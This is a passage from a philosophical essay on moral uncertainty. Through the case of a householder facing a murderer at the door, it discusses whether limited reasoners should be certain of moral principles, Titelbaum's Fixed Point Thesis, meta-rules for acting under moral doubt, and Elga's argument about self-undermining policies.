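Suppose the householder has credence 0.6 in "never lie" and 0.4 in Constant's principle. A standard measure of a credence's inaccuracy is the squared difference between the credence and 1 if the principle is true, or 0 if it is false. If she keeps her credence in "never lie" at 0.6, her expected inaccuracy is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she raises it to 1, her expected inaccuracy is 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.4. An ideal reasoner is certain and scores 0 because she knows which principle is true, but the householder lacks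 that knowledge, so adopting the same certainty would make her expected score worse.

Limited reasoners also have evidence about their own limits. Tarsney points out that thoughtful people still disagree about morality after centuries of argument, and that many societies accepted slavery and leaving unwanted infants to die. People also tend to be overconfident. When researchers ask for a range that is 90% likely to contain some date or quantity, the right answer falls outside it much more than 10% of the time. Nobody can run that test on moral judgements, but it would be surprising if people were much better calibrated about ethics. Moral philosophers also disagree about method, whereas mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof. Some philosophers start from self-evident axioms, and others start from judgements about cases, the nature of rational agency or imaginary bargains.

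Limited reasoners must still meet some demands of logic. Michael Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), argues that a theory which never required certainty about logical truths would also have to give up its rules about consistency. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 that if all humans are mortal, Socrates is. She can be up to 0.1 more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is, and learning that Socrates is mortal may no longer support the general claim. Even Garber's calculator, which allows doubt about what entails what, requires certainty about the simplest logic of "and", "or" and "not".

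A sensible compromise is to require certainty only about truths that are obvious enough for the agent to recognise. In ethics, these might include the claim that torturing babies for fun is wrong. Tarsney is sympathetic to the view that even this claim deserves a credence slightly below 1, but the difference would hardly ever matter. The compromise would not require certainty about "never lie" or about any precise claim about how much moral weight a promise has.

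The argument is also awkward for defenders of the application view. If reflection can establish which silences are lies and how much a life weighs against a promise, then an ideal reasoner, like Pettigrew's ideal agents, could doubt only the facts. Such a reasoner would lose most doubts about application as well as the doubts about principles.

### Mistakes about rationality

Titelbaum's own argument concerns real agents. Its conclusion, which he calls the *Fixed Point Thesis*, is that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. On most subjects, a rational person can be wrong because her evidence is misleading. Titelbaum thinks this can't happen when the subject is rationality itself. He sets aside mistakes about ordinary facts, such as misreading a rule scribbled on a napkin.

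He starts from the *Akratic Principle*, according to which it is irrational to have a belief or intention while believing that rationality forbids it. (*Akrasia* is the Greek word for acting against one's own judgement.) The householder would violate this principle if she thought, "The stranger is a murderer, but it is irrational for me to believe that."

Suppose the man's sword and threats are such good evidence that rationality requires her to believe he is a murderer. A persuasive friend tells her that rationality forbids her to believe this. Titelbaum's argument shows that she can't rationally agree with the friend:

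1. Suppose she can. Then some fully rational set of attitudes for her includes the belief that rationality forbids her to think the man a murderer.
2. If that set doesn't include the belief that he is a murderer, it isn't fully rational, because her evidence requires that belief.
3. If it does include the belief, it violates the Akratic Principle.
4. So there is no such set, and she can't rationally agree.

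This covers only one kind of mistake about her own situation. To extend it, Titelbaum considers rules of rationality such as "believe what reliable people tell you". If a reliable person tells you that it is irrational to believe what people tell you, following the rule gives you a belief that you then think is irrational. An exception for testimony that contradicts the rule isn't enough, because a reliable person might instead say, "Either it is irrational to believe what people tell you, or you have no hands." That doesn't contradict the rule, but since you can see your hands, you would still conclude that it is irrational to believe what people tell you. Titelbaum therefore gives every rule an exception for claims that contradict the truth about what rationality requires, so that no evidence can make it rational to hold a false view about rationality.

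Suppose Greg does a calculation correctly, and then a thousand expert mathematicians tell him that his figures support a different answer. According to Titelbaum, the thesis implies that it would be irrational for Greg to accept their answer. Titelbaum admits that this feels preposterous. He is willing to consider that Greg may be in a dilemma in which every response is irrational in some way, but he thinks giving up the Akratic Principle would be worse.

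In *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, Claire Field (2017) questions, among other things, Titelbaum's suggestion that everybody has a justification, independent of experience, for believing the truth about what rationality requires, and that no empirical evidence can outweigh it. Field says he doesn't explain why anyone should believe this. Most recent defenders of such justification think that evidence can defeat it, and requirements that vary with a person's situation are less obvious than simple logic. Her objection to Titelbaum's explanation of his result is fair, but the four steps above don't depend on that explanation.

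Field's other reply is harder to answer. If the Akratic Principle leads to the Fixed Point Thesis, one can either accept the thesis or give up the principle. Someone has good reason to give up the principle if she is more confident that Greg should listen to the mathematicians than that akrasia is always irrational. But giving it up means accepting that Greg could rationally keep his answer while believing he ought to change it, which is also odd.

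Even if Titelbaum is right, his thesis rules out false beliefs about what rationality requires, but not doubts. He deliberately words it so that a person with no opinion on the matter doesn't violate it. The householder could suspend judgement about whether it is rational to trust testimony without making the kind of mistake he describes. His thesis would require certainty only if we added that rational agents must be certain of truths about what rationality requires, as many Bayesians say about logic. That assumption caused trouble in the argument about ideal reasoners.

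### From rationality to morality

The Fixed Point Thesis is also about rationality, while the householder's principle is about lying. Someone who agrees with Kant that moral requirements are requirements of practical reason can apply the thesis to both. If reason forbids all lies, believing that it permits some is irrational. If reason permits lying to the pursuer, Kant himself was irrational to deny it, however carefully he had thought about it.

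Titelbaum says his argument works for any kind of requirement that has its own version of the Akratic Principle, so without Kant's assumption, one needs a moral version. He is less sure that such a principle holds for reasons in general. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man is about to drink a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. On Williams's view, the fact that it is petrol gives the man a reason not to drink it, but no reason to *believe* that he shouldn't.

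A moral version would be that it is always morally wrong to do what one believes to be morally wrong. But Huckleberry Finn doesn't seem to do anything wrong when he helps his friend, though he believes it is wrong. He may be irrational, but that is a different criticism. If the moral version is false, step 3 has no moral counterpart, and the argument doesn't show that morality forbids mistaken beliefs about morality.

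Brian Weatherson uses a case much like the householder's to argue that what people should do can differ from what they should believe they should do. Brilliant Kantian professors have taught Frances that it is always wrong to lie, and then a man with an axe comes looking for her flatmate. Weatherson thinks she should lie but also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that if the professors' expertise is a good reason to believe them, it is an equally good reason to do what they say. Conversely, if rationality requires her to lie, whatever makes that so also counts against what they taught her. This is a good reply about what it would be *rational* for Frances to do, but it leaves open whether lying would be right.

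Zach Barnett's *Rational Moral Ignorance* (2021) takes up that question. Barnett compares three norms that might apply to Frances:

- The *transparent* norm tells her to do whatever she believes is right. Few philosophers accept it, since it would excuse a sincere Nazi.
- The *translucent* norm tells her to do whatever it is rational for her to believe is right. If her trust in the professors is rational, she should tell the truth.
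- The *opaque* norm takes account of her evidence about the facts but not her evidence about which moral theory is correct. On any plausible theory, it tells her to lie.

Barnett argues that the opaque norm fits better with what a good person would do. The translucent norm seems easier to follow because Frances doesn't have to know the true moral theory, but she must still know what it is rational for her to believe. If akrasia in belief can be rational, Frances could rationally believe that lying is wrong and also rationally think that this belief is irrational. She would then be no better placed to follow the translucent norm than the opaque one. Barnett argues that such akrasia can be rational, and concludes that people should sometimes act against moral convictions they rationally hold.

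Titelbaum has to reject that argument, because it contradicts the Akratic Principle. Someone who extended his thesis to morality would object at an earlier step, by denying that Frances's belief is rational. Barnett assumes without argument that people can have rational but false moral beliefs. The assumption seems reasonable, because people learn much of their ethics from others, who are sometimes wrong.

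If Barnett is right, certainty could make matters worse for Frances. Suppose she is certain of "never lie" and allows herself to doubt only how it applies. Telling the axeman that her flatmate is at the police station is plainly a lie, so she has no doubt that the principle forbids it, and she reveals where her flatmate is.

### Rules for doubting rules

A householder who may doubt her principles still has to answer the pursuer, and an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes why this is difficult. A utilitarian who doesn't know which act will produce the most utility can maximise expected utility. If she also doubts utilitarianism, she needs a *meta-rule* for acting under moral doubt, such as "maximise expected moral value". But she can doubt the meta-rule too, and then she seems to need a meta-meta-rule, and so on.

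Suppose again that the householder has credence 0.6 in "never lie" and 0.4 in Constant's principle. Telling the truth is better by 10 units if the first is true, and lying is better by 100 if the second is. Under the meta-rule "follow the most probable principle", she should tell the truth. Under "maximise expected moral value", she should lie, because 0.4 × 100 = 40 is more than 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she can't decide between these meta-rules, she needs a third rule to choose between them, and she can doubt that one too.

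This is an argument for certainty only if the series of rules must either go on forever, so that no rule guides her, or end with a rule she is certain of. It can also end with rules that agree. If her credence in Constant's principle rises to 0.6, both meta-rules recommend lying, and she doesn't have to be certain of either. She does assume that one should do what every plausible rule recommends, but that is much easier to accept than any of the rules.

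Even when the rules disagree, the argument doesn't establish which rule she must be certain of. It might be a rule for choosing between meta-rules, which isn't about honesty at all. The theologians' reflex principles were certainties of this sort, and the traveller could have used them just as well if he had doubted that the law about meat existed.

The essay also describes a problem for anyone who gives advice about moral doubt. Tim recommends meta-rule A, and you tell him you can't decide between A and B. If he repeats that you should use A, he is ignoring your doubt, even though he offered A because you were in doubt. If he offers a further rule, it may conflict with A, and he then has to say which to follow.

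### Following a rule without being certain of it

The regress assumes that a person who doubts a rule can't act on it without a further rule that permits her to. Field describes "innocent agents", whose beliefs are exactly as rationality requires even though they have no opinion on some or all questions about what it requires. For example, a person can avoid contradicting herself without having considered whether contradictions are always irrational. Field adds that skilled people often have false beliefs about what their skill involves.

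She compares the demand for such opinions to an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a further premise, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another of the same kind. No number of premises will be enough, because drawing a conclusion is an act, not another belief. Kant's regress about applying rules ends similarly. The householder can therefore act on a meta-rule without having any opinion about whether it is correct, let alone being certain.

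The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives a more psychological answer. Its author wouldn't bet a life on knowing the strings of a guitar, but can play a chord without thinking about them. Playing the same chord on a banjo takes conscious effort. Only conscious doubt makes a person wonder what to do, so only then is a further rule needed, and in practice such doubt soon ends.

The author doesn't think this removes the moral problem. Suppose a doctor isn't sure whether a medicine is safe for your child. She might prescribe it despite her doubts, or she might drink a lot of coffee, feel a rush of confidence, and then prescribe it. The child is in as much danger either way. Similarly, if the householder's doubts about lying vanish when she sees the sword, she feels better about her answer but has no more reason to think it's right.

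Thinking about meta-rules can still make a person less reckless. The doctor who can't decide whether to prescribe the medicine is quite sure she shouldn't give the child turpentine, so even an unguided choice isn't random. According to the essay, a person who makes such a choice is usually acting on some rule without having considered the alternatives. Considering them lets her give some weight to each rule she finds plausible. The essay supports this with I. J. Good's 1967 argument that gathering more evidence is almost always worthwhile. But Good assumed that gathering evidence takes no time or other resources, whereas the householder has to use time to gather hers while the pursuer is at the door.

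### Policies that recommend themselves

A rule may also bear on whether to keep following it. *Conciliatory* views say that you should move towards the opinion of an equally well-informed person who disagrees with you. *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield 2010) gives the example of two economists who disagree about interest rates. Suppose one has credence 0.9 that rates will fall and the other has 0.1. On a simple conciliatory view, both should move to 0.5.

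Now suppose they disagree about the conciliatory view itself, again with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Under that view, the first economist should lower her credence in it to 0.5. Conciliating would then put her credence about rates at 0.5, and standing firm would leave it at 0.9. If she gives the two options equal weight, she ends up at 0.7, but the conciliatory view requires 0.5. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that such views can give incoherent advice about disagreement itself. He prefers a view that recommends giving ground on many other subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement.

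The exemption looks arbitrary. Elga responds with an imaginary complaint to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. A reader points out that it has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight straight years, and asks the editors to apply their usual standards. But the editors can't coherently recommend one toaster while telling readers to trust a rival magazine that recommends another. Elga thinks that, likewise, no fundamental policy can coherently recommend abandoning itself.

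David Lewis had made a similar point about methods for drawing conclusions from evidence in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate, and argued that nobody could fully trust a method that failed this test.

But a method can pass Lewis's test without giving its user certainty. Suppose the householder is choosing between three methods, with credence 0.4 that her own is the best and 0.3 for each of the others. The best one, whichever it is, gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the other two do so 60% of the time. Her own method has an expected accuracy of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%, and each rival has 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%. She should keep using her method even though she thinks one of the others is probably better.

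The economist can avoid the problem in a similar way. She can keep conciliating, and keep her credence about rates at 0.5, while unsure whether conciliating is correct. This doesn't violate the Akratic Principle, because she suspends judgement about whether her credence is irrational, rather than believing that it is. Elga's argument is a problem for her if she also insists that her doubts about a policy must change how she uses it.

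It has even less force against doubts about ordinary moral principles. "Do not lie" isn't about which principles to believe, so it can't imply that we should stop believing it. Utilitarianism might imply that we should stop believing it, if people would be happier believing that promises matter for their own sake. But the right act could still be the one that produces the most happiness, because Bales distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the procedure people use to decide what to do.

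If a person revises her principles in light of cases, her fundamental policy is that method of revision. Elga's argument gives her a reason to keep using the method while she has nothing better to judge it by, but no reason to keep a principle such as "do not lie" if the method leads her to give it up.
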